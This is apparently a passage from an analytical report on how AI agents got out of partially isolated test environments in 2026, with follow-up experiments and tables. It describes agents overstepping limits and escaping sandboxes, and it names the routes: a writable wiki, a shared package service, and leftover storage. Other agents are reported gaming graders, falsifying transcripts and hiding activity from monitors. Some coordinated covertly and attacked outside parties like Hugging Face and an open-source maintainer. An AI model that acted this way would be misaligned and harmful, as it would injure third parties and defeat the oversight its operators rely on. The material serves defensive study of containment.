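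The two views can be reconciled. The misconfiguration explains why the models could reach outside organisations, and the biased reasoning explains why they kept going once they had. Anthropic still believes that none of this would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended, but owners now have less reason to expect an agent's own judgement to make up for a mistake in the network. Some monitors have the same weakness. A new monitor that Anthropic tested, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it also accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated.

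METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, agreed to investigate all four incidents, initially for eight weeks, with access to records and to Anthropic's staff. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported the arrangement in October. No findings from the investigation seem to be public, so the account of these seven runs is still Anthropic's own. METR published a separate review that month, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but it was based only on the company's August risk report and had been agreed before Anthropic offered the wider access.

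### A web that should have been read-only

OpenAI let some of its agents read web pages but, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026), intended their environment to stop them from posting code or content to the internet. In May and June 2026, agents under this kind of restriction left thousands of messages on DseWiki, a largely dormant German-language site for programmers that anyone can edit.

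The rule depended on websites keeping reading separate from writing, and some did not. OpenAI controlled the environment its agents worked in, but not how other people had built their websites.

The agents used the wiki as a message board. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reported that they shared tips for cheating on the tests OpenAI was giving them and for hiding their behaviour from human monitors. According to TechSpot, one agent posted a way round a restriction, and another reported 14 minutes later that it had worked.

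The agents also kept the channel open when a moderator deleted their posts. The moderator thought the first posts were spam and deleted them on 2 June, according to a timeline by the programmer Simon Willison. The posts came back in far greater numbers two weeks later. When the moderator deleted pages in alphabetical order, agents made backup copies with names beginning "ZZZ" so that the deletions would reach them last.

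Of the 2026 incidents discussed so far, this one is the most directly relevant to partial disconnection. OpenAI had deliberately restricted a channel but left part of it open, and the agents used that part to communicate on a large scale. Nobody appears to have asked them to, and Sydney Von Arx, one of the researchers who found the posts, thought it "extremely unlikely" that OpenAI wanted this.

It is less clear how far the case applies to ordinary work. Ars Technica thought the agents were probably taking a test of their hacking abilities. If so, they had a reason to look for ways around restrictions, as the agents in Irregular's exercises did. But some of the tasks outsiders have identified look more like routine research. *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) mentions agents cooperating on a question about cancer statistics in Iowa.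 An agent that breaks a posting rule to answer such a question would worry many more owners than one that breaks it in a hacking exercise.

### How many posts, and whose

Published figures for the wiki differ, mostly because they measure different things. Reuters reported more than 15,000 edits, while Ars Technica reported 18,000 messages under 3,700 self-chosen names. The two figures are compatible because Reuters gave a minimum and one edit may not correspond to one message. An agent could use several names, so there may have been fewer agents than names. Willison's figure of about 13,000 covers only the busiest week, when the agents were making more than one edit a minute.

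Reports also disagree on whether the activity lasted six weeks or two months. In Willison's timeline, it began on 24 May, stopped on 22 June, and resumed for a final brief burst on 1 and 2 July, a span of just under six weeks. "Two months" seems to describe the same period loosely. The Next Web's *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* states that nobody noticed until late August, but the moderator had noticed the edits, apparently without knowing what was making them.

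The number of other sites is even less certain. The researchers who reported the wiki soon added ten more. Nolan put the figure at 12 or more, and Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* cites a group of volunteers who had traced likely activity to at least 14. These lists probably overlap, and most finds consist of only a few posts. Von Arx told Reuters all the estimates were incomplete.

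The question of who ran the agents on DseWiki is largely settled. The researchers had pointed to account names that mentioned OpenAI, traffic from a cloud service the company sometimes uses, and visits from internet addresses it owns. The names are weak evidence, since anyone can choose a name, but the addresses are stronger, and OpenAI later confirmed the incident. It is less clear who ran the agents on most of the other sites. Axios reported that volunteers could read what the agents had posted there but usually couldn't tell who was running them, and that OpenAI had acknowledged only the German wiki. Some of those posts could come from another developer's agents.

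OpenAI first said it couldn't comment on a report it had not reviewed. After Reuters published the story, the company confirmed the incident, called it a case of misalignment similar to ones it had already disclosed, and argued that the industry had no standard for reporting such events. Unnamed employees told Reuters they had known about the wiki for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. The researchers think the company knew by June, because the activity stopped abruptly after visits from addresses linked to OpenAI, but this is an inference from the timing.

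Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, noted that the European code OpenAI had signed sets reporting deadlines, but not for an event of this kind. The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report from OpenAI but would not say when it arrived. Forlini (2026), in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*, reported that OpenAI published its first six reports under the new framework on 17 September. Helmut Leitner, who hosts DseWiki and five of the other affected wikis, told Reuters that OpenAI had not been in touch. By then, the site's operator had spent hours cleaning up.

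The delay also affected companies that had no connection to the wiki but rely on read-only rules for their agents. Until September, they had no public warning that such a rule had failed on this scale.

### Internet access on purpose

Agents run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also acted against outsiders in July 2026, but AISI knew its network was open. It had given the agents internet access so they could download tools and work under the same conditions as a human attacker. It had also switched off the filters that developers use to block dangerous requests. Each agent ran in a sandbox that separated it from the rest of AISI's systems.

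AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs by seven models on two simulated networks. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions by agents on the live internet, across 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. The remaining five models took none in their 44 combined runs.

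In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several people to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no real-world harm, but it considered several cases close calls because someone's vigilance, rather than a technical barrier, had prevented harm.

AISI reports that no agent tried to break out of the sandbox or attack its systems. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), however, relays a finding by Anthropic that in six runs Mythos 5 repeatedly guessed at the test computer's password. The two accounts may both be right, because guessing that password is not necessarily an attempt to leave the computer. The agents did not need to escape, because they could reach everything they attacked outside the sandbox over a connection that AISI had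 given them.

The open connection also linked agents that were supposed to work separately. One left public messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge. Later agents found and used accounts and other material it had left. OpenAI adds that GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another company's agent had left in public. AISI's sandboxes kept the agents away from its own systems, but agents in separate sandboxes can still share material if they can all write to the same outside service. GitHub was that service for AISI's agents, as DseWiki was for OpenAI's.

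Written limits on what the agents could attack also failed to restrain them reliably. AISI's instructions put several systems out of bounds, and in some runs they mistakenly ruled out the network that the agent needed for the intended solution. According to XenoSpectrum, Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden network in seven of the ten runs where it had these faulty instructions. Those runs are an unfair test of obedience, because the task looked impossible without that network. But owners make mistakes in instructions as well as in network settings, and AISI found that agents sometimes overstepped even when the instructions were sound.

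AISI had not tried to cut the agents off from the internet, so this incident can't show that partial disconnection fails. It does supply a rate, which the other cases lack. All 122 runs had internet access, and about 8% led to unsanctioned action. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 runs in which Claude might have had internet access, and found six of the seven runs described above. Dividing six by 141,000 would not give a comparable rate, because that total doesn't establish how many of the runs were really online, and the search missed others that were. AISI's 8% is also limited, because it comes from one exercise in which an unusually aggressive model made up over a third of the runs and the agents' whole task was to attack something.

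AISI's researchers also provide some of the independent evidence that Anthropic's account lacks. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model often gave invalid reasons for concluding that the people it was attacking were simulated. They saw similar but less prominent results in other companies' models. The same bias appeared here as in Irregular's exercise, although the two exercises were different.

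AISI's monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began. Staff stopped the runs and isolated the machines within about an hour. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models, and admits that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as models improved.

### What a test of the network would have found

Each of these failures had a different cause, and a test that exposed one could easily have missed the others.

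Irregular's environment had a channel open by mistake. Anyone who tried to load an outside web page from inside it would probably have found the problem in minutes. Anthropic says that carefully validating every internet route before an evaluation starts is one of the measures that could have prevented the incidents. It has since set requirements that partners must meet before they run its unreleased models without the usual safeguards.

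The same test would have revealed no problem with OpenAI's read-only access, because the agents were supposed to be able to load web pages. Even a test of whether they could post might have missed the problem if the testers had used a site that kept reading and writing separate. The rule failed because it relied on assumptions about other people's websites, and nobody can test every site. An owner could allow only sites that somebody has examined, but the agent would then lose most of the web, which is presumably why OpenAI wanted a read-only rule.

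No test would have found a fault in AISI's network, because it was working as its owners had decided it should. That decision needed to change, and AISI now requires its staff to justify internet access for each evaluation. It is also adding finer network controls and monitoring that can block an action as it happens. Anthropic still wants models that behave well when such barriers fail, but AISI (2026) holds that a test environment must prevent harm from models "regardless of whether they behave as expected". After these incidents, that is the safer assumption for anyone who deliberately leaves a channel open.

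## The OpenAI package-service incident of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was running a test that it had cut off from the internet, but it had deliberately left open the service that supplied the agents' software. The agents got out through that service and then broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The incident prompted Anthropic to search its records. More is public about this failure than about any other case of partial disconnection involving AI agents. OpenAI has published a dated technical account, and outside researchers have analysed the agents' messages. OpenAI also repaired the service and restarted its tests a few days before the break-in, so the record shows how well a typical repair worked.

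### One permitted service

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can turn a weakness in a program into a working attack. The company had switched off the filters that normally block such work to measure the most its models could do. Each agent had its own sandbox with a command line and other ordinary tools, and OpenAI intended the agents to work separately.

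The sandboxes had no direct internet connection, but the agents needed software packages, which are ready-made code that other programs build on. OpenAI therefore let them use Artifactory, a package store made by JFrog that OpenAI ran on its own network. Artifactory fetched packages from the public registries and kept copies for the agents. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, this setup was meant to reduce direct contact with the outside and make installation more reliable. OpenAI (2026) called the environment "highly isolated" when it first disclosed the incident on 21 July.

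Artifactory was therefore a transitive path, like the update server in the laboratory example. OpenAI had confined it less tightly than it had confined the agents, so the company was in effect relying on it to pass on only packages.

Artifactory also connected the agents to each other. Many sandboxes used the same login, and the software isn't designed to keep users' activity separate, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), produced with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. An agent looking through the store could see what other agents had been fetching. The agents were therefore not fully isolated from each other, even while they all used the service as OpenAI intended.

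### Notes in May and an alert in June

Agents first misused Artifactory during training, well before the July tests. On 8 May, an agent had a spreadsheet task that depended on online files it couldn't open. It tried to make Artifactory fetch them and failed, but wrote a file into the store in the process. On 12 May, another agent that lacked a file left a note asking whether anyone had it. Other agents found such notes the next day and started adding their own.

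The agents left notes using the login that OpenAI had given them for installing packages, so they didn't have to break anything. Even a version of Artifactory with no security flaws would presumably have let them do this, as long as the login allowed them to write.

By 26 May, agents had reached the internet through Artifactory, partly by using information from the notes. On the same day, agents in an unrelated experiment created and wrote to a repository on Hugging Face through another permitted service, which gave some experiments controlled access to web content. OpenAI has no evidence connecting this second case to the July break-in, but the case suggests that the problem wasn't limited to one package store.

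An internal OpenAI team noticed the message board and some of the forbidden internet access in late May. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), a reconstruction based on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference, reports that the company began training a new, "highly persistent" model on 11 June. This model could use Artifactory and benefit from the messages that earlier models had left there. It later led the attack on Hugging Face.

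On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator control of Artifactory, and a monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and found that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a way to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff still advised that the run didn't have to stop. The run continued for another week, until the agents' activity overloaded Artifactory and took it down late on 4 July.

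### Repaired, and open again within two days

OpenAI responded much more strongly to the outage than it had to the alert. On 5 July, responders found an unauthorised user and altered settings, took Artifactory offline and cancelled the agents' credentials. By the next day they had built a new copy, removed the shared login from new experiments, blocked the routes that agents had used to become administrators, and restricted the kinds of request that agents could make. The rebuild also cleared the message board, which OpenAI describes as a side effect. The company restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

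The repairs worked at first, and agents' three early attempts to reach outside addresses through the new copy failed. But just after midnight on 8 July, about 47 hours after the new copy came online, an agent reached a public website. Later that day the agents had a message board again. They had previously written their notes in files, but now they put them in folder names. They could create folders with the minimal permissions needed to install packages. METR found that another board, elsewhere in Artifactory, had been active about five hours before this one.

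Over the following days, agents used several previously unknown flaws in Artifactory to get past OpenAI's controls. On 10 July, one of them found 14 working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and posted them on the board. Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, gained administrator access to part of its infrastructure, and downloaded four private code repositories.

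Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, reports that Hugging Face counted 17,600 actions during the attack, most of which failed. Forlini dates the start of the attack to 9 July, two days before OpenAI's date for the compromise, probably because the earlier date includes preparation. On 9 July, agents took over an application belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal, which they later used as a base for attacking Hugging Face. Modal's own systems were not breached.

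Artifactory was also a fast channel, since a service that can deliver large software packages can deliver other large files, including stolen data. On 12 July, an agent used it to bring in a 731-megabyte file. At one bit per second, the rate the Orange Book's guideline accepted for covert channels, the transfer would have taken about 185 years.

The agents gained nothing from the attack. Most of those on the board had tasks that no OpenAI model had solved, and they were working together to fool ExploitGym's automatic scorer. They already knew how to produce the correct answers. They believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them, though OpenAI's version did not, and they hoped Hugging Face's data would reveal how the scorer worked.

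### What outside investigators could establish

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the main message board between 8 and 13 July, posting over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests, so the great majority never used the board. But of 533 agents already established on the board when the attack began, over 90% joined in.

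The board made it much easier for a rare discovery to spread. If each agent independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way out, the probability that at least one of 20,000 agents succeeds is about 86%. The owner has to deal with one or two escapes if the agents can't communicate, but every agent that reads a shared message board can learn the same route. An owner who runs many agents therefore has reason to treat channels between sandboxes as seriously as channels to the internet, even when the agents are all copies of the same model.

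OpenAI set a narrow scope for the investigation, which excluded the events in training, the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems, and the effectiveness of the company's safeguards and repairs. The outside researchers could therefore confirm that agents had communicated and attacked Hugging Face, but the account of what OpenAI changed in early July comes from OpenAI itself.

The data was also incomplete. METR estimates that it had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified some of the recorded actions. The cases METR found were all small, obvious tests, but it acknowledges that it might have missed subtler ones. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions except where the report notes it. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000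 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

The researchers needed that access because they had around 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents. These agents made mistakes that the researchers took some time to notice. The agents also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and METR couldn't rule out that it had presented some of the evidence misleadingly. The approximate number of messages is probably right, since it comes from a copy of the store's contents, but the explanations of what the agents in the attack were trying to do deserve more caution.

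### The July repairs as a test

OpenAI's July repairs were an unplanned test of a common response to a channel that has leaked, which is to block the misuse already seen and keep the service.

The repairs seem to have delayed the agents in regaining administrator control of Artifactory by several days. They tried and failed on 9 July, and succeeded only on 13 July, by a different method. But by then they had used Artifactory to reach the internet and attack Hugging Face, neither of which required administrator control.

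Blocking particular uses worked so badly because the service was still a channel between agents. It still contacted the internet when an agent asked for something, and it still stored traces of one agent's activity where another could see them. Agents could no longer leave notes in the old way, but they were still interfering with each other in Goguen and Meseguer's sense. A list of forbidden requests would have prevented this only if it covered every visible effect.

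On 5 July, the responders found what looked like a server taken over by an intruder, and their repairs would have been sensible for that problem. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for the response didn't know about the message board or understand the significance of the agents' communication. Yet an internal team had seen the board in late May, and responders had described it on 27 June. The company had the information it needed to recognise the channel, but that information didn't reach the people who decided what to repair.

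The incident has weaknesses as an experiment. It happened once, without a comparison group. The agents were unusually likely to look for a way round the repairs because they were taking a hacking test with reduced safeguards, and the main model had been trained while the first board and the first route to the internet were open. A less persistent agent might have taken much longer than 47 hours, or never tried. The incident is still strong evidence against relying on this kind of repair for capable agents, because OpenAI had just examined the service, knew that agents had abused it, and had good reason to believe that it had fixed the problem.

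### What remained in shared storage

Agents also benefited from material that earlier agents had left behind. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model in a separate test searched a part of Artifactory's storage that anyone could read without logging in. They found material from the earlier attacks that let them make themselves administrators again.

These agents didn't need contact with the ones that had left the material, which could have finished running days earlier. Shared storage is a channel from earlier runs to later ones, so stopping one run and starting another does not separate them if both use the same store. Clearing the storage between runs would close that channel. OpenAI had cleared it in early July, but only as a side effect of rebuilding the service.

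The run on 19 July went further than the earlier ones inside OpenAI. The agents gained administrator control of a research cluster (a group of linked computers) and created new connections that may have exposed part of OpenAI's internal infrastructure to the internet. Until then, agents had mostly used channels that somebody had left open. Once they controlled the systems that set the network's boundaries, they could open new channels, and a list made before the test would no longer have been accurate.

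### Removing the service

Hugging Face found the break-in first and announced it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about Artifactory on 19 July, but nobody yet linked it to the attack on Hugging Face. On 20 July, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and warned Hugging Face. It replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials because of the attack.

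OpenAI then took much broader measures than it had two weeks earlier:

| | Repairs of 5 and 6 July | Response from 20 July |
|---|---|---|
| Package service | Rebuilt and put back into use | Blocked, then removed from the agents' environment |
| Outbound network access | Still possible through the package service | At first denied to all experiments in that environment |
| Message board | Cleared as a side effect | 311 storage areas disabled |
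| ExploitGym | Restarted with the other cybersecurity tests | Blocked from running |
| Main model | Still in use | Reported shut down by 23 July |

In early July, OpenAI closed particular routes through Artifactory and relied on the agents not finding others. From 20 July, it treated Artifactory itself as the channel. The main advantage of this approach is that it doesn't depend on anyone knowing how agents might misuse the service. The flaws that agents exploited after the first repairs were previously unknown.

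It was also far more disruptive. Agents that can't install packages can't do many ordinary programming tasks, and OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026). In early July the company had restarted its tests within about two days. That difference helps explain why an owner would try the narrower repair first.

We can't tell how much of the improvement came from removing the package service, because OpenAI shut down the test and the model at the same time. After reporting that every experiment with this family of models had stopped, OpenAI found another version still in use and shut it down on 29 July.

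Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* that agents had escaped a sandbox again in September, and that the security upgrades OpenAI had made since July were insufficient. OpenAI has since moved to offline environments, which it describes in *Securing our frontier model training environment*.

### Isolation or training

People who have written about the incident disagree about whether the main fault lay in the isolation or in the models.

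In *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, security engineer Horatau (2026) blames the incident on poor isolation. Horatau points out that OpenAI had separated the agents but given them all "a shared component with network access", and calls this a classic failure of segregation. Designers of modern sandboxes, such as those in web browsers, assume that hostile code will eventually escape, so they add further barriers to limit the damage. In Horatau's view, OpenAI put a model trained to find security flaws into an environment not designed to hold hostile code.

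According to *Media Monitor* (2026), Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told MIT Technology Review that the known escapes came from one cluster of activity in May and June, involving the same few models and flawed testing procedures that OpenAI had since dropped. But on the day of the interview, OpenAI disclosed the September escape, the first since it had taken preventive measures, so dropping the old procedures had not been enough to prevent escapes.

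Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* takes the opposite side. It accepts that a perfectly configured test might have contained the model, but argues that anyone who doesn't treat the incident as a misaligned AI going rogue is missing the point. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, similarly criticises OpenAI for treating its problem as mostly prosaic.

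OpenAI first understood the incident mainly as a security issue, but in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* it later attributed the incident to "models resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks". In its August account, OpenAI identified four patterns in the models' behaviour: cheating on tasks, persisting when a task seemed impossible, communicating without permission, and adopting other agents' goals. It also blamed missing safeguards and flaws in the package service. On isolation, OpenAI's technical report states that the lack of direct internet access "proved insufficient when workloads can reach and exploit shared services". In this case, a workload is an agent's run.

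There is good evidence that training mattered. OpenAI reviewed records from a training run that contributed to the main model and found that attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems became more common as training went on. Serious cases of unauthorised communication, such as agents sharing data, also rose sharply. Agents sometimes earned a reward for completing a task this way, which would have encouraged them to do it again. Clearing the message board in July didn't remove anything the model had learned while using it.

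The agents also responded differently to the same open channel. Some read the board, concluded that the attack was unethical and left. Others acknowledged that attacking Hugging Face was probably unauthorised but carried on, and one did so after a different agent posted a go-ahead that it had no authority to give. If the isolation alone explained the attack, we would expect the agents to have behaved more alike.

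After the incident, OpenAI ran a model on ExploitGym with the instructions and software that ChatGPT's users get, and measured how often it tried to compromise infrastructure. The rate fell by a hundredfold or more in some cases. Even so, a sandbox may have to hold thousands of agents. If a hundredfold reduction had applied evenly to the 700 attackers, about seven would have remained, and a single agent was enough to find the 14 Hugging Face credentials.

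Better monitoring might have stopped the attack even if neither fault had been fixed. OpenAI calculates that the system it now uses to monitor models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. It had such monitors before the incident but did not run them on these tests. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) quotes a New York Times report that two employees had told executives months earlier that the newest models weren't being properly monitored during testing. According to the employees, the executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible. But staff would still have had to act on an earlier alert, and those who received the 27 June alert let the run continue.

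Training led many agents to look for a way out, and they found one through the package service. I doubt that fixing either the training or the isolation would be enough on its own, but the isolation seems the more serious fault in this case. OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computers, with safeguards reduced, so it needed a sandbox that would hold even if the models behaved badly. Instead, the sandbox relied on thousands of agents using a connected service only to install packages, and OpenAI had known since late May that some of them were using it for other things.

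## Experiments on when agents look for other routes

An open channel matters only if an agent uses it. Some agents did so in the 2026 incidents, but the incidents don't show why, because nobody held other conditions constant. OpenAI and Anthropic have since searched their records for patterns. They have also run tests in which they changed one condition and compared the results, which gives better evidence of causes.

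In *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*, Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026) measured whether models can break out of a common kind of software sandbox. They told the models to escape in their benchmark, SandboxEscapeBench, so it doesn't measure whether models would try to without being told.

### Unsolved tasks and long runs

ExploitGym, the hacking test behind the Hugging Face attack, has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has solved. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board were among those 198. If each task counts once, the agents discussed at most about 15 of the 700 tasks that some model had solved, and they were about 47 times as likely to discuss an unsolved task as a solved one.

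A task that no model has solved isn't necessarily impossible. According to METR, ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the target programs can't be exploited through the weakness the task specifies. That would be roughly 270 to 360 tasks, so models have presumably found the right answer to some of them by another route.

The agent that founded the main message board partly fits this pattern. It discovered that it could create folders in the package store, and seven hours later, after concluding that its task was impossible, it used a folder name to ask other agents for ideas. But it had been probing the store for hours before that, so the impossible task explains the request for help better than it explains the probing.

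These findings are correlational. Hard tasks may prompt agents to look for other routes, but they may also just keep agents running longer. An agent that solves its task submits the answer and stops, while one with an unsolvable task continues and has more time to come across a message board, whatever its reason for looking around. METR couldn't separate these explanations because its data covered only agents that had used the board, so it couldn't compare them with agents that faced equally hard tasks and didn't use it.

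Participation also rose with reasoning effort, which is how much text a model may produce while thinking. This comparison is closer to an experiment because OpenAI set the effort levels itself, some of them far above what its products offer. The comparison would be fair if each level had a similar mix of tasks and models. Even then, agents at higher levels might have participated more only because they had longer to find the board.

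OpenAI's training records suggest a more specific cause. The infrastructure probing increased during training and was particularly common when a tool or internet access that the agent expected was missing or broken. In one training task, an agent had to give a post on a practice social media site a particular time, but the site had no function for this. The agent explored its environment, found that its browser had administrator rights, and used them to change the time, which earned it a reward.

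### Changing what the agent is told

After the incident, OpenAI measured the hundredfold fall in a preliminary experiment. The baseline was a model with the brief, generic instructions that OpenAI gives research models. OpenAI changed the instructions and the software together, so we can't tell from the result which of them mattered.

The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) describes AISI's tests of the model, which OpenAI released in September 2026. The tests were simulated hacking exercises in which previous attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be on by accident. AISI changed only the instructions. When the instructions didn't mention whether the internet was allowed, Astra acted outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs (12%). When they ruled out internet use more explicitly, Astra did so in 2 of 500 (0.4%).

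This may help explain the incidents in Irregular's environment. The instructions there included a claim that the agent had no internet access, but no rule against using the internet. Once the claim turned out to be false, the agent had no instruction that covered its situation.

Anthropic found a similar difference when it restarted Claude Opus 4.7 from points in the record of the model's attack on a real company. With nothing changed, the model acted against the company's system in about 69% of restarts. Adding a registration record for a long-established business, which made the company look more real, left the rate at about 67%. A notice on the system that access was not permitted cut the rate to 23%, and nearly all of the remaining activity was reading without changing anything. A note from the operator forbidding access cut the rate to zero.

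Claude Mythos 5 was harder to deter. Anthropic restarted it from just before it committed to publishing its malicious package and gave it clearer evidence that the setting was real. It acknowledged that the target might be real more often, with the rate rising from about 11% to 88% of restarts, but it still acted outside its sandbox about 45% of the time. One line stating outright that the machine was on the public internet stopped it from publishing by the original route, but in 22% of those restarts it searched for a simulated place to publish instead.

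Instructions could also lose their effect quickly. A reminder to touch only the systems named in the task stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of restarts when it was the last thing the model had read, but in only 40% when the model had taken three turns since reading it. Anthropic suspects a kind of momentum, in which the model's recent activity outweighs the rule. A rule stated once, at the start of a run of thousands of actions, may therefore be less effective than a short test would suggest.

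### Replaying the incidents

A restarted model inherits any plan already in the record, so Anthropic also built scenarios that begin from scratch. An AI auditor creates the environment and tries to draw out bad behaviour.

In one scenario, a hacking exercise is misconfigured so that its only solution lies outside the permitted scope, on a simulated internet. Anthropic counted severely harmful actions, such as faking an identity, planting malicious software, deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system. In another scenario, the model has a software engineering, data or server maintenance task that it can't complete without probing or breaking the boundary of its sandbox.

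| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action, hacking exercise | Runs with an attempt to cross the sandbox boundary, ordinary work |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

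Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did much better than Mythos 5, as Anthropic emphasises, but Mythos 5 was unusually bad, and in the hacking exercise the two newer models did no better than Opus 4.6 and 4.7. The improvement is clearer in ordinary work, which matters more to most owners because few of them ask an agent to attack anything.

A good result in one scenario doesn't guarantee a good result in the other. Mythos 5.1 never tried to cross the boundary in ordinary work, but it took a severely harmful action in a third of the hacking runs.

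The percentages are probably too high to use as forecasts. The auditor was looking for bad behavior, and Anthropic doesn't know how often impossible tasks or unclear permissions arise in normal use. AISI's exercise in July offers a rough check because its agents were on the real internet. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs (21%) in that exercise, compared with 82% in Anthropic's scenario. However, the two exercises used different tasks and different definitions of a bad action.

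A replication is also a simulation. In every run where a model did severe harm, it had said it believed at least part of the setting was fake, and it was right. A model that misbehaved only after correctly recognising a simulation would do no harm on the real internet. Mythos 5 is not such a model, because it wrongly judged that at least part of the real internet was fake. We don't yet know whether Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1 would misbehave only in simulations.

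Anthropic also simulated a simplified version of the attack on Hugging Face, with a task that the model couldn't complete honestly, a vulnerable package service and a message board. None of the eight models in the table attacked, but a variant of Opus 4.8 did in 38% of runs. Anthropic had deliberately trained this variant in settings that encourage reward hacking, which means earning the reward without doing the task as intended. The result gives some support to OpenAI's suspicion that rewarding such behaviour in training contributed to the real attack.

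### Newer models and remaining channels

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built its own test from some of the hardest ExploitGym problems, hiding a second flag in nearby infrastructure that the model had no permission to attack. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the Hugging Face attack, made a substantial attack on that infrastructure in 55.4% of runs. GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI reported a lower figure for Sol, 48%, when it launched Astra, perhaps because that figure includes lower effort settings.

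Astra solved the assigned problem in only 1.3% of runs, so it nearly always failed and still left the second flag alone. But the same model went outside AISI's simulated exercise 12% of the time when its instructions didn't mention the internet. OpenAI acknowledges that a rate of zero on two planted services is limited evidence about other tasks.

Another of OpenAI's tests resembles partial disconnection more closely. An agent is given a browsing task but can't connect to the internet, only to a simulated message board that contains harmful instructions, such as to disclose private information. Both models found the board in at least 97.5% of runs. Sol engaged with it in 84% of runs and followed the instructions in 52%. Astra engaged with it in 27% and never followed the instructions. OpenAI had repeatedly revised this test to provoke bad behaviour, so the difference between the models is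 more informative than either model's rates.

Rates in ordinary work are much lower. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks with each model and counted actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as getting round security controls or deleting data without approval. Its monitor flagged 73 for Sol, about one task in 740, and 34 for Astra, about one in 1,600. In 9.6% of these tasks, Astra's reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded tasks where either model showed such signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol.

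### When the task needs what the owner removed

Blocked or impossible tasks recur in both the incidents and the experiments. OpenAI's agents first misused the package store in May because OpenAI had unintentionally given them impossible tasks that depended on files they couldn't reach. In Irregular's environment, the internal research model began searching elsewhere after an automatic 24-hour limit shut down its target. The early version of Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its own target unreachable. Opus 4.7 made about 1,800 unsuccessful moves against the intended target before turning to the real company.

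This pattern suggests that cutting off a resource an agent needs, without changing its task, may itself prompt the agent to look for a substitute. Suppose the head of the university laboratory asks the agent to compare each week's measurements with newly published ones. If someone unplugs the campus cable, the agent can no longer get the published figures that way, but it is still expected to make the comparison and is still connected to the update server and the printer.

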